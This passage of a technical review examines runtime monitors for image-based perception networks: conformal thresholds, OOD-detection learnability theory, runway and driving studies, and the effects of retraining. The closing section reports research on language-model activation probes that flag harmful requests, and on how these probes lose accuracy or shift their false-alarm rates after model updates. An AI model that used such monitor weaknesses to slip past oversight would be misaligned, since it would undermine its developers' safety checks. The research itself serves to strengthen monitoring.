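3. They calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. At this rate, the chance of seeing so few errors would be only δ/k, where k is the number of thresholds they will try.
4. If the bound is below the target, they loosen the threshold, and otherwise they tighten it. They repeat this about log₂ m times, halving the range each time.

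With 5,000 calibration images and δ = 0.001, the procedure tests 13 thresholds. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% would then require at least 943 accepted images, even if none of them were wrong.

The table shows results for δ = 0.001 on fresh images. The last column is calculated from the other figures. Its ImageNet value is a minimum, because it counts only the correct answers that the loosest tested threshold accepted.

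| Network and data | Target error rate | Measured error rate | Coverage | Correct answers discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% | about 17% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% | about 11% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% | about 2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2% | 1.64% | 25.9% | at least 65% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5% | 4.74% | 48.8% | at least 36% |
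| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10% | 9.88% | 65.0% | at least 19% |

The guarantee held in every row, but the share of correct answers rejected varied greatly. At a 2% target, the CIFAR-10 network, which was wrong on only 6.5% of images, lost about a ninth of its correct answers. The ImageNet network, which was wrong on about a quarter of images, lost about two thirds.

The method does not guarantee any level of coverage, which depends on how well the score ranks the images. When a VGG-16 network answered 60% of ImageNet images, its error rate on those images was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with a score based on how much the output varied when parts of the network were switched off at random.

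The guarantee also requires the calibration images and the later images to be independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose a monitor is calibrated in clear weather, where the network is wrong on 20% of images. The monitor catches 93% of these errors and rejects 10% of correct answers, so 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. The guarantee does not cover fog, because foggy images come from a different distribution. If the network's error rate rises to 45% in fog and the monitor catches only 60% of the errors while still rejecting 10% of correct answers, 27% of the accepted answers will be wrong.

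Conformal risk control, a newer method, has the same limitation. As *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains, the method keeps the expected value of a bounded loss below a chosen level, provided the loss moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. The residual hazard meets this condition because a stricter threshold can never let more errors through. The method also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration and test data were equally likely to arrive in any order. A run of foggy images after 5,000 clear ones breaks this assumption.

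### Whether OOD detection can be learned

A detector that recognised every new condition could in principle warn developers when such guarantees no longer apply. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined whether an algorithm can learn to recognise unknown classes from familiar data alone. They call the task learnable if, as training data grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that its family of models can achieve. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unknown data under consideration.

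Ordinary classification can meet this standard without any assumption about the distribution of the data, but OOD detection cannot. One obstacle is that in-distribution and OOD inputs can overlap. Suppose a network is trained only on cats, and some dogs look exactly like cats. It is best to accept these images if dogs are rare and to reject them if dogs are common. The training data contain no dogs, so they can't be used to estimate how common dogs are.

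Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, standard neural networks can learn OOD detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that offers little practical reassurance. There are 256³⁰⁷² possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, and with a single known class, the family of models must also include almost every way of dividing the possible inputs into known and unknown.

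Detection is learnable under stronger assumptions. If every unknown input lies at least a distance τ from every familiar one, and the input space is closed and bounded, a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds with enough data. It is still largely an open question whether a detector can learn to spot unknown objects that closely resemble known ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar limits for AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common unknown objects are, in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

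*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result and adds positive ones. Even when known and unknown inputs don't overlap, detection is unlearnable without further assumptions, whatever rule the algorithm uses and however many training images it gets in each case. If a share α of inputs is unknown, every algorithm has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) in some cases. With 10% unknown inputs, that is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error of a monitor that accepts everything.

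Garov and Chaudhuri also found that smoothness can replace distance as a condition, so that detection is learnable if the probability density of either the familiar or the unknown data cannot change too abruptly from one point to the next. However, without a limit on how widely the familiar data spreads, nobody can say in advance how many training images will be enough. They suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have such properties.

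None of these theorems guarantees that the monitor preserves the network's generalisation. When all unknown inputs are far from the training images, Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training image. It will reject an image of a pedestrian in fog that lies outside this distance, even if the network recognises the pedestrian. The theorems cover only mistakes on familiar and unknown data, so they don't include this loss.

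### Arbitrary new conditions

No monitor can have a guarantee for every new condition, because the same inputs can have different correct labels. Two possible worlds could have the same training images and the same faint shapes in fog, all of which the network labels "pedestrian". The shapes are pedestrians in the first world and road signs in the second. The monitor receives identical information in both, so its decisions are the same. If it rejects 30% of the shapes, it loses 30% of the correct answers in the first world and misses 70% of the errors in the second. These two percentages add up to 100 at any threshold.

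Telling the two worlds apart requires further assumptions or information. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which is about systems that learn from demonstrations and can hand over to an expert, similarly says that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assumptions about the structure of the problem or the freedom to abstain. Under El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy, the system answers only when all the candidate rules agree. If the true rule is among them, every answer is right in any conditions, including fog. But the candidates may disagree about every foggy image, in which case the system would never answer in fog.

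Researchers have developed this idea in two ways. In PQ learning (2020), the algorithm receives labelled data from the old conditions and unlabelled data from the new ones, then selects which new inputs to answer. In testable distribution shift, the algorithm can reject the new conditions entirely, as a carmaker might exclude fog from a car's operating conditions. Both approaches need data from the new conditions before they can accept or reject anything, so neither applies to the first foggy image a car records.

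Other recent work aims for better results under shift but offers no guarantee. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. By this lemma, a monitor that discards a given share of correct answers catches the most errors if it ranks images by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an image's features are among right answers with how probable they are among wrong ones. This gives the same ranking as Chow's p. The paper's practical scores combine distance from the training data with the network's logits, much as CANARY combines distance with softmax. They outperformed existing methods under covariate shift. However, fog can change both probabilities in the ratio, so a score estimated beforehand may no longer be the best one.

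A system can also adjust its threshold as it runs. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) presents a method that uses partial feedback on a system's answers to learn when to abstain, without assuming that data are drawn independently from a single distribution. The method could suit a service whose users report mistakes. A car rarely receives feedback on whether a rejected detection was correct, so it would lack the information needed to detect that its threshold has become too strict.

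## Measurements in runway detection and driving

Without feedback in operation, engineers depend on labelled tests. Dario and colleagues published one in April 2026 for a network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. They reported both the errors the monitor caught and the correct outputs it rejected, for ordinary images and for images with added fog, blur or noise. Driving studies usually report less about what their monitors reject, but they include real images from other countries, which the runway study lacks.

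### A runway detector with three monitors

The runway images come from LARD, a public collection made mostly with Google Earth. Dario and colleagues trained YOLOv5-n, a small object detector suited to real-time use, on 6,410 images of 22 runways. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. By their strict standard, one missing or badly placed box makes the whole image an error. Three monitors check each image in turn:

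1. The operating-conditions monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with a fixed landing cone. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, and its roll must not exceed 10°. In flight, GPS and inertial sensors would supply these numbers. In the experiment they came from records stored with each image, so sensor errors played no part.
2. The image-statistics monitor computes four properties of the picture: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It fits a curve to each property over the training images and rejects a new image if any property falls in the extreme tails, such as the outermost 1%.
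3. The internal-feature monitor is a box monitor on the network's last layer before the output. Dario and colleagues built it only from correct detections.

Only the third monitor can use this detector's response to an image, because the first two decide before the network runs.

### Results on ordinary images

Without a monitor, the detector makes an error on 20.2% of the test images. Its published recall of 78.1% implies an error rate of at least 21.9%, because each image contains exactly one runway, but the figures below use the 20.2% on which Dario and colleagues scored the monitors. The table converts their safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost into shares of the errors and of the correct outputs.

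| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected per error caught | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 3.5 | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% | 3.7 | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 20% | 8% | 1.7 | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions and image statistics | 37% | 34% | 3.7 | 19.5% |
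| Operating conditions and internal features | 37% | 25% | 2.7 | 17.6% |
| Image statistics and internal features | 35% | 25% | 2.8 | 18.0% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 3.2 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors reject about 900 of the 2,212 images. They catch nearly half of the errors, but they also discard 39% of the correct outputs, so the error rate among accepted images falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

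The image-statistics monitor discards 3.7 correct outputs for every error it catches, little better than the four that random rejection would discard. It caught about 91 errors among the 422 images it rejected. Random rejection would have caught about 85 on average, and chance could easily produce that difference. Adding this monitor to the other two discards about 4.7 more correct outputs for each additional error caught, the same ratio as rejecting at random from the images the other two accept. Leaving it out would restore about 240 correct outputs without raising the error rate among accepted images.

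Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement each other, because combining them yields nearly the sum of their separate safety gains. This is weak evidence, since monitors that reject images independently at random show the same pattern. Three random monitors with the same rejection rates would together achieve 85% of the sum of their separate gains, compared with 76% for the three real monitors.

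The internal-feature monitor is clearly better than random rejection, since it catches a fifth of the errors and rejects only 8% of the correct outputs. It may miss the other four fifths partly because it checks only the values that belong to reported boxes, so it has nothing to examine when the detector reports no box. The detector's precision and recall imply that this happened in nearly half of the images with a missed runway.

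Whether monitoring is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed error is than a discarded correct output. If it is less than about 1.7 times as bad, the detector does the least harm without a monitor. Between 1.7 and 4, the internal-feature monitor alone is best, and between 4 and about 4.7, it is best to add the operating-conditions monitor. Above that, rejecting every image does less harm than any of the combinations. An error during a landing is probably far more than five times as bad as a discarded correct output, so by this calculation the best decision would be not to use the detector at all. The calculation treats each image separately and assumes a harmless fallback, but it shows that these monitors are far from making the detector usable.

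### Where the operating conditions end

The operating-conditions monitor rejected 20.5% of the test images. The detector was right on 78% of these, compared with 80% of the images inside the landing cone. Dario and colleagues had removed all images outside the cone from the training data, leaving 64% of LARD's original training set. The monitor therefore rejected images to which the detector had generalised with almost no loss of accuracy, even though they were outside its stated operating conditions.

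They do not count correct answers outside the operating conditions as generalisation worth keeping, although their availability cost includes these answers. Even on the images inside the cone alone, the other two monitors together reject 24% of the correct outputs, which is a large loss for catching only 33% of the errors.

The position of the boundary is also a design decision. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revised the operating conditions because the original dataset included unrealistic approaches. It allows a roll of up to 30° when the aircraft is more than 4,500 metres from the runway, and reduces the limit to 10° within the last 2,500 metres. An aircraft 5,000 metres away with a roll of 25° would fail Dario and colleagues' check but could satisfy the new one. *LARD 2.0* also defines a tolerance band around the cone, so that developers can treat near misses separately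 from clear violations.

They also point out that all the synthetic images in the original dataset come from one source, and that it covers only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic. Results for the 79 test runways may therefore be weak evidence of how well a detector would choose among parallel runways at a large airport.

Operating conditions can predict errors much better than they did here. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) flew a drone to detect people on a landing site, using mannequins in place of people. The detector's operating conditions were an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second, a camera angle within 10° of vertical and a fixed area. They based these limits on the available training data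 and engineering judgement. They broke at least one limit on six of the twelve flights, for instance by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45°.

The detector had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.51 on 587 labelled images from all flights. Inside the operating conditions, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87. The difference is much larger than in the runway study, probably because the drone went far outside those conditions. A person seen from 80 metres covers few pixels, whereas a runway looks much the same from slightly outside the landing cone as from inside it.

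Torens and colleagues do not report how many correct detections the filter would have removed. Their two recall figures imply that at least 41% of the labelled mannequins were in images outside the operating conditions, so the filter improved performance by excluding a large part of the test data. A drone in normal service would rarely exceed its limits this often, so the filter would both help less and discard less.

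### Fog, blur and noise

Dario and colleagues then altered the test images with five effects, each at three strengths, producing 15 altered test sets. The operating-conditions monitor could not detect these changes because the recorded positions of the aircraft stayed the same, so they tested only the other two monitors. The table shows the weakest and strongest version of each effect.

| Effect | Detector right | Image statistics: errors caught | Image statistics: correct outputs rejected | Internal features: errors caught | Internal features: correct outputs rejected |
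|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, weak | 72% | 85% | 80% | 23% | 12% |
| Brightness, strong | 40% | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |
| Defocus blur, weak | 75% | 30% | 35% | 22% | 11% |
| Defocus blur, strong | 38% | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |
| Fog, weak | 76% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Fog, strong | 71% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Frosted blur, weak | 73% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Frosted blur, strong | 59% | 70% | 73% | 20% | 18% |
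| Gaussian noise, weak | 68% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 18% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

In the heaviest fog, the detector was right on 71% of images, only nine percentage points less than without fog. The image-statistics monitor discarded 94% of these correct outputs. It caught 96% of the errors, but it rejected 95% of all images, and random rejection at that rate would have caught 95% of the errors.

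The other altered sets gave similar results. In five of the 15, the monitor rejected every image. In six more, it rejected a larger share of the correct outputs than of the errors. In the remaining four, it rejected a larger share of the errors, but by at most about five percentage points. The monitor can detect that conditions have changed, but its rejections give almost no information about which of the altered images the detector gets wrong.

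The runway monitor was based on a drone monitor by Torens and colleagues, who found theirs well suited to recognising a faulty camera. They stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the pictures. The edge measure never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 on the other flights, so a simple threshold would have separated the two perfectly. They did not report how well the detector found people through the tape. This seems to matter, because the runway monitor rejected nearly every image with weak noise although the detector was right on 68% of them.

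In fog, the internal-feature monitor accepts most of the correct outputs but misses most of the errors. In the heaviest fog, it lowers the error rate among accepted images from 29% to 26%. Under noise, it is worse than no monitor. At the strongest noise level, it rejects 46% of the correct outputs and only 6% of the errors, so the accepted images contain a larger share of errors than the full set. Missing boxes may again explain this. If strong noise usually stops the detector from reporting a box, the monitor can react mainly to the few images in which the detector still reports one.

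Dario and colleagues recommend running the image-statistics monitor first, then using the internal-feature monitor for finer distinctions. In heavy fog, few images reach the second monitor. The image-statistics monitor alone accepts 5.3% of images, and the combination accepts 4.4%.

They defend the high rejection rate by arguing that such conditions are relatively rare, so caution towards abnormal images is acceptable. Rarity does reduce the total loss. If one image in a hundred showed heavy fog, the image-statistics monitor would discard correct outputs in fog on only 0.7% of all images. But it also discards correct outputs on 15% of ordinary images, which this argument does not cover. Rarity also reduces the number of errors caught in fog, so the monitor still discards 2.4 correct outputs there for each error it catches.

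A stronger defence is that the stated operating conditions require clear daylight without fog or rain, although the experiment's monitor checks only the landing cone. Under Dario and colleagues' convention, rejecting foggy images then does not count as a loss of generalisation. That argument does not cover noise from an ageing camera sensor on a clear day, and excluding fog and rain leaves pilots without the system in weather that the detector could often handle.

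Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems, and call the loss of availability a major open challenge for all three kinds of monitor. They chose simple monitors to illustrate each kind, so better ones may well reduce availability less.

### Checking the geometry instead of the picture

A runway has a known shape, which allows a check that does not depend on how familiar the image looks. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a method that GPS receivers use to find faulty satellite signals:

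1. A network locates the four corners of the runway and estimates the uncertainty of each coordinate.
2. The system calculates which position and attitude of the aircraft would best explain these corners, given the real runway's dimensions.
3. It projects the real corners back into the image from that position and measures the disagreement with the network's corners, relative to the stated uncertainties.
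4. It rejects the output if the disagreement is too large to be chance. Developers set this limit by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms.

The four runway corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and attitude account for six unknowns, which leaves two redundant measurements for the check. If the network finds the corners correctly in fog, the check can accept the answer, however unusual the image is. This makes the check a promising way to preserve generalisation.

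Valentin and colleagues tested the check by moving the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position in the network's output. The altered outputs were clearly separate from the normal ones. Nobody has yet shown how the check performs on the network's natural errors. It also has two known weaknesses. If all four corners shift together, they may fit a plausible but wrong position, and the check will accept them. If the network underestimates its uncertainty, the check treats small errors as impossible and raises more alarms, perhaps enough to make the system unusable.

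The second weakness could bring back the loss of generalisation. The network was already slightly overconfident on ordinary images, and its stated uncertainties needed to be about 20% larger. If fog made its errors larger without raising the stated uncertainty, the check would reject corners that were accurate enough for landing. Valentin and colleagues used only LARD images and call for further tests on real images.

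### Filtering unfamiliar street scenes

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested monitors that examine the camera image before another network assigns a class to each pixel. Their best monitor takes features from Grounding DINO, a large pretrained vision model, and uses a normalizing flow to estimate how probable these features are among the training images. A normalizing flow is a network that converts a complicated distribution into a simple one whose density is easy to calculate.

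The training images came from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from German cities. The test images came from the Indian Driving Dataset, which contains unfamiliar objects and surroundings. Keser and colleagues ranked the Indian frames by the probability the monitor assigned them, then kept the top 75%, 50% or 25%. The table gives mean intersection over union for three segmentation networks, and mean accuracy (the share of pixels labelled correctly, averaged over classes) for the first network.

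| Frames kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 | ResNet-50, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% | 62.8% |
| 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% | 63.6% |
| 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% | 64.8% |
| 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% | 65.2% |

The segmentation score improves each time more frames are discarded, so the monitor finds frames that are harder for the networks, although it never examines the networks. The gains are small for the number of frames lost. Discarding three quarters of the frames raises the ResNet-50 network's score by 5.8 points and its mean accuracy by only 2.4. For the other two networks, mean accuracy falls slightly when the share of frames kept drops from 50% to 25%.

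Keser and colleagues do not give results for the rejected frames, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Their measure pools pixels from all frames, but treating the scores as simple averages over frames gives the ResNet-50 network approximately 49.4% on the most familiar quarter of frames and 44.3%, 40.5% and 40.1% on the successively less familiar quarters. The three quarters that the strictest filter rejects average about 41.6%, close to the 43.6% for all frames, so the network handled most of the rejected frames about as well as usual. It did hardly worse on the least familiar quarter than on the one before it, so the monitor is better at finding the easiest frames than the hardest.

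The experiment also does not address where to set the threshold. In a separate test, the same monitor with a threshold that accepted 95% of the German frames accepted practically none of the Indian ones, which Keser and colleagues count as near-perfect detection. But a car with that threshold would have almost no segmentation on Indian roads, even though the ResNet-50 network's mean accuracy there is 63%.

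Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, report how the network performed on the frames that each monitor flagged. Their network, LaneSegNet, maps the surrounding lanes using seven cameras. A frame counts as a failure if the predicted lanes are on average more than half a metre from the true ones. The average error over all 4,439 test frames was 0.50 metres.

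| Monitor | Frames flagged | Average error, flagged | Average error, retained | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar camera features | 49.6% | 0.55 m | 0.45 m | 63.6% |
| Unfamiliar features of the bird's-eye view | 15.9% | 0.66 m | 0.47 m | 72.9% |
| Internal features, trained on failures | 32.3% | 0.64 m | 0.44 m | 78.0% |
| Predicted lanes, trained on failures | 33.2% | 0.65 m | 0.43 m | 82.5% |

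The first monitor flagged half of all frames, and the predicted lanes in those frames were on average only ten centimetres less accurate than in the rest. The best monitor used only properties of the predicted lanes, such as their length, curvature and confidence, and adding the network's internal features brought no clear improvement. Advani and colleagues found the same with VAD, a network that plans the car's path. A monitor that used the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path had an AUROC of 92.4%, compared with 86.8% for one that used internal features.

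These results support the earlier finding that a network's output is a strong baseline for detecting errors. They also suggest that a filter based on the segmentation network's own output, which Keser and colleagues did not test, might have gained as much accuracy while discarding fewer frames. Advani and colleagues' measure is also incomplete, because it leaves out frames in which none of the predicted lanes matched a real one.

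### Rejecting pixels on roads in other countries

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) use a monitor that accepts or rejects each pixel separately, so a system can discard part of a frame and keep the rest. The monitor uses the Mahalanobis distance to compare the network's scores for a pixel with those of correctly classified training pixels of the same predicted class.

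Henriksson and colleagues tested three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on real images from Germany, the United States and Israel. Their two hypothetical requirements were that the risk, defined as one minus intersection over union, must not exceed 15% and that the monitor must accept at least 50% of the pixels. The table shows how many pixels each network could keep at 15% risk.

| Test images | DeepLab with ResNet-101 | PSPNet | DeepLab with MobileNet |
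|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, other German cities | 98.7% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 93.5% | 86.2% | 46.4% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 42.7% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.1% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

The monitor works well on German roads filmed with a similar camera, where the network needs it least. Most combinations meet the risk limit there while discarding few pixels. On American and Israeli roads, meeting the limit would require discarding more than 99% of the pixels, although the best network's intersection over union there is still about 57%. Even with half of the pixels discarded, the lowest risk on those images was 28.6%.

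Many of the discarded pixels must have been correct. For the network with MobileNet, the monitor's AUROC fell from 88% on Cityscapes to 54% on the Israeli images, where it rejected correct pixels at almost the same rate as wrong ones. With PSPNet, a stricter threshold raised the risk on several test sets, because the monitor removed correct pixels and kept errors. Tightening a monitor for unfamiliar surroundings can therefore make the accepted output less reliable as well as less complete.

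The choice of network made more difference than the choice of threshold. PSPNet was the best of the three networks on Cityscapes, with an intersection over union of 82.5%, against 81.0% for DeepLab with ResNet-101. On the American images, PSPNet dropped to 46.9% and DeepLab to 57.5%. The monitor also separated correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones better on DeepLab, so choosing a network by its Cityscapes results would have led to both worse generalisation and worse monitoring.

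Henriksson and colleagues call a test set out-of-distribution if no threshold meets both requirements. That label can depend on a small difference, as DeepLab with ResNet-101 fails on A2D2 with a risk limit of 15% but would pass with 15.24%. The results are optimistic because the range of thresholds was adapted to each image, which a car could not do while driving. They may also be too harsh in part, since the datasets differ in camera position and in how annotators divided the classes, and some of the counted errors may reflect different labelling conventions.

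### Time, fallbacks and real weather

The runway study and both of these segmentation studies evaluate each image separately. A moving vehicle can often wait for the next image, so how much a rejection matters depends on whether others follow. With all three runway monitors, the system rejects 41% of ordinary images. If the rejections were independent, all ten images would be rejected in about one of every 8,000 runs of ten, and the aircraft would nearly always have a recent output. In the heaviest fog, the image-statistics monitor rejects 95% of images, and the same calculation gives ten rejections in more than half of such runs. Successive images resemble each other, so real rejections probably cluster more than independent ones would.

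Some driving monitors use sequences of inputs, and their results depend strongly on the setting. *Taming Silent Failures* describes one that tracks objects from frame to frame and raises an alarm if a nearby pedestrian disappears from the detector's output.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) recorded no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, so the true rate is at most 3.6% of scenarios with 95% confidence. The monitor in *Gating Before Commitment* (2026), which tries to anticipate conflicts with other road users, raised 7.5 false alarms per minute on eight minutes of footage of unfamiliar highways from another dataset. Its lane estimator looked for a yellow centre line, which these roads did not have.

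None of the runway or segmentation experiments includes a fallback, so every discarded correct output counts as an equal loss. Torens and colleagues describe how the loss could vary for an air taxi. If the system wrongly stops a landing, the aircraft can hover and try again, use another site or ask a pilot for help. This is safe as long as one of these options remains, but repeated false alarms could use them up. Torens and colleagues also ask whether a network may resume work once the aircraft is back within its operating conditions. If it may not, one brief departure from those conditions means losing all its later outputs, including the correct ones.

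In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), an alarm switches the car to a second perception system that uses no machine learning, and the car records the scene for retraining. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reviews methods in which a foundation model chooses or generates a fallback during operation. Such methods reduce the loss more when the substitute copes better with the scenes that triggered the alarm. Henriksson and colleagues add that rejecting an output does not remove the danger and only signals that the vehicle should proceed with caution.

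Rejection rates measured on synthetic weather are also a poor guide to rejection rates on the road. Keser and colleagues' best monitor rejected all images with synthetic raindrops on the lens, but it accepted about 35% of images of real rain when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Another of their monitors accepted 67% of images with light synthetic fog but only 3% with real snow. Dario and colleagues left LARD's real landing footage out of their test because they had trained the detector only on synthetic images. Both the detector's 71% accuracy in heavy fog and the monitor's rejection of nearly all those correct outputs therefore still need testing in real fog.

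## What happens when the network or the monitor is retrained

The tests so far pair one finished network with one finished monitor, but developers often keep training a network after its release. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, point out that makers of self-driving cars use data from their fleets to improve the driving network. Retraining changes the network's model scope, the set of inputs on which it is correct. A monitor fitted to the old network may then reject outputs that are now right and accept others that are now wrong.

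### Rarer errors and the same monitor

Suppose first that retraining only makes errors rarer, and the monitor still catches the same share s of them and rejects the same share q of correct outputs. If the network's error rate is e, the monitor's precision, the share of its rejections that are justified, is

precision = es / (es + (1 − e)q).

The table shows the result per 1,000 outputs for a monitor that catches 80% of errors and rejects 10% of correct outputs.

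| Network's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Precision | Errors among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% | 0.2% |

The monitor distinguishes correct outputs from errors equally well in every row. It looks worse as the network generalises better, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to discard by mistake. With the first network, it discards one correct output for every two errors it catches. With the last, it discards about 12 for every error it catches, so using it there is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about 12 times as much harm as a discarded correct output.

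To return to a precision of 67% at an error rate of 1%, the monitor would have to catch the same 80% of errors while rejecting only 0.4% of correct outputs. Loosening the threshold alone would not achieve this. A monitor that follows Chow's rule would automatically reject fewer outputs if its confidence estimates were accurate for the new network, because more outputs would reach the required probability of being correct. But those estimates usually come from the old network, and retraining can also change which kinds of error remain.

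### A learned driving controller with a fixed safety monitor

Terrosi and colleagues tested what happens to a monitor when the system it guards improves. In the CARLA driving simulator, a car was driven by a neural network trained through trial and reward (reinforcement learning). The safety monitor was a conventional program that used a separate laser scanner. It tracked obstacles, estimated their relative speed and braked if the car came too close to stop safely.

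They saved the controller at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios. These combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Each run had two parts:

1. The controller drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, and the simulator recorded its actions.
2. The simulator replayed the same actions with the monitor running. The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, and any earlier alarm counted as false.

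This procedure tests the monitor on exactly the crashes the controller would have caused. If the monitor could brake at any time, a false alarm might slow the car and prevent the dangerous situation. The table gives the results for ordinary traffic and for traffic with twice as many vehicles.

| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor, ordinary traffic | Crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor | Crashes per km without monitor, twice the vehicles | Crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
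|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The controller alone was much safer at stage 5 than at stage 2, but the monitor prevented a smaller share of its crashes. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, the controller alone crashed 26% less often at stage 5 than at stage 2, while the car with the monitor crashed 18% more often. The car with the monitor was also less safe at stage 5 in the other three traffic conditions, although the difference in ordinary traffic is small enough to be due to chance.

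In ordinary traffic, crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from 0.38 to 0.17 per kilometre between these two stages, while those it could not prevent stayed at about 0.12. The extra training therefore mostly prevented crashes that the monitor could already prevent.

This undermines one way of arguing that a system is safe. Engineers might measure the monitor's success rate once, measure the crash rate of each new controller separately, and multiply that crash rate by the share of crashes the monitor misses. This takes far less testing than measuring the rare crashes of the complete car. With the success rates from stage 2, the method predicts 0.107 crashes per kilometre for stage 5, averaged over the four traffic conditions, but the measured rate was 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller.

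They present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Even the best controller crashed about once every 3.5 kilometres, and the five stages came from a controller still early in its training. The simulation left out accidents caused by needless braking. At stage 5 the monitor raised false alarms in 0.5% to 0.8% of the moments when the car was safe, which at ten simulation steps per second is one every 13 to 20 seconds on average. In the two conditions with extra vehicles, the false-alarm rate doubled between stages 1 and 5 while the controller's crashes became rarer. Both changes must have lowered the monitor's precision.

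This monitor detects hazardous situations rather than unfamiliar inputs, and it uses neither the camera image nor the network's activations, so the figures don't measure how well an OOD detector would perform. But a similar effect seems likely if developers retrain a network on the images its monitor rejected. The network would learn to handle those images, and a larger share of its remaining errors would be on images the monitor accepts.

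### Refitting the monitor to the new network

Retraining can also change what a network's activations mean, which is a problem for monitors that use them. A box drawn around the old network's activations for "pedestrian" may no longer contain the new network's activations for the same images. Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues note in *Into the unknown* (2023) that developers have to recompute such a monitor whenever they retrain the network.

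The most detailed measurements of how unchanged monitors perform after a network is updated come from language models, whose developers use small classifiers called probes to detect harmful requests and other risks from a model's activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, then updated the models while leaving the probes unchanged. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases, while fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the activations but in a different form.

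A monitor can also fail while its AUROC stays the same. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking does not change, but more inputs cross the fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the language model with an updated version. In 10 of 18 tests the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

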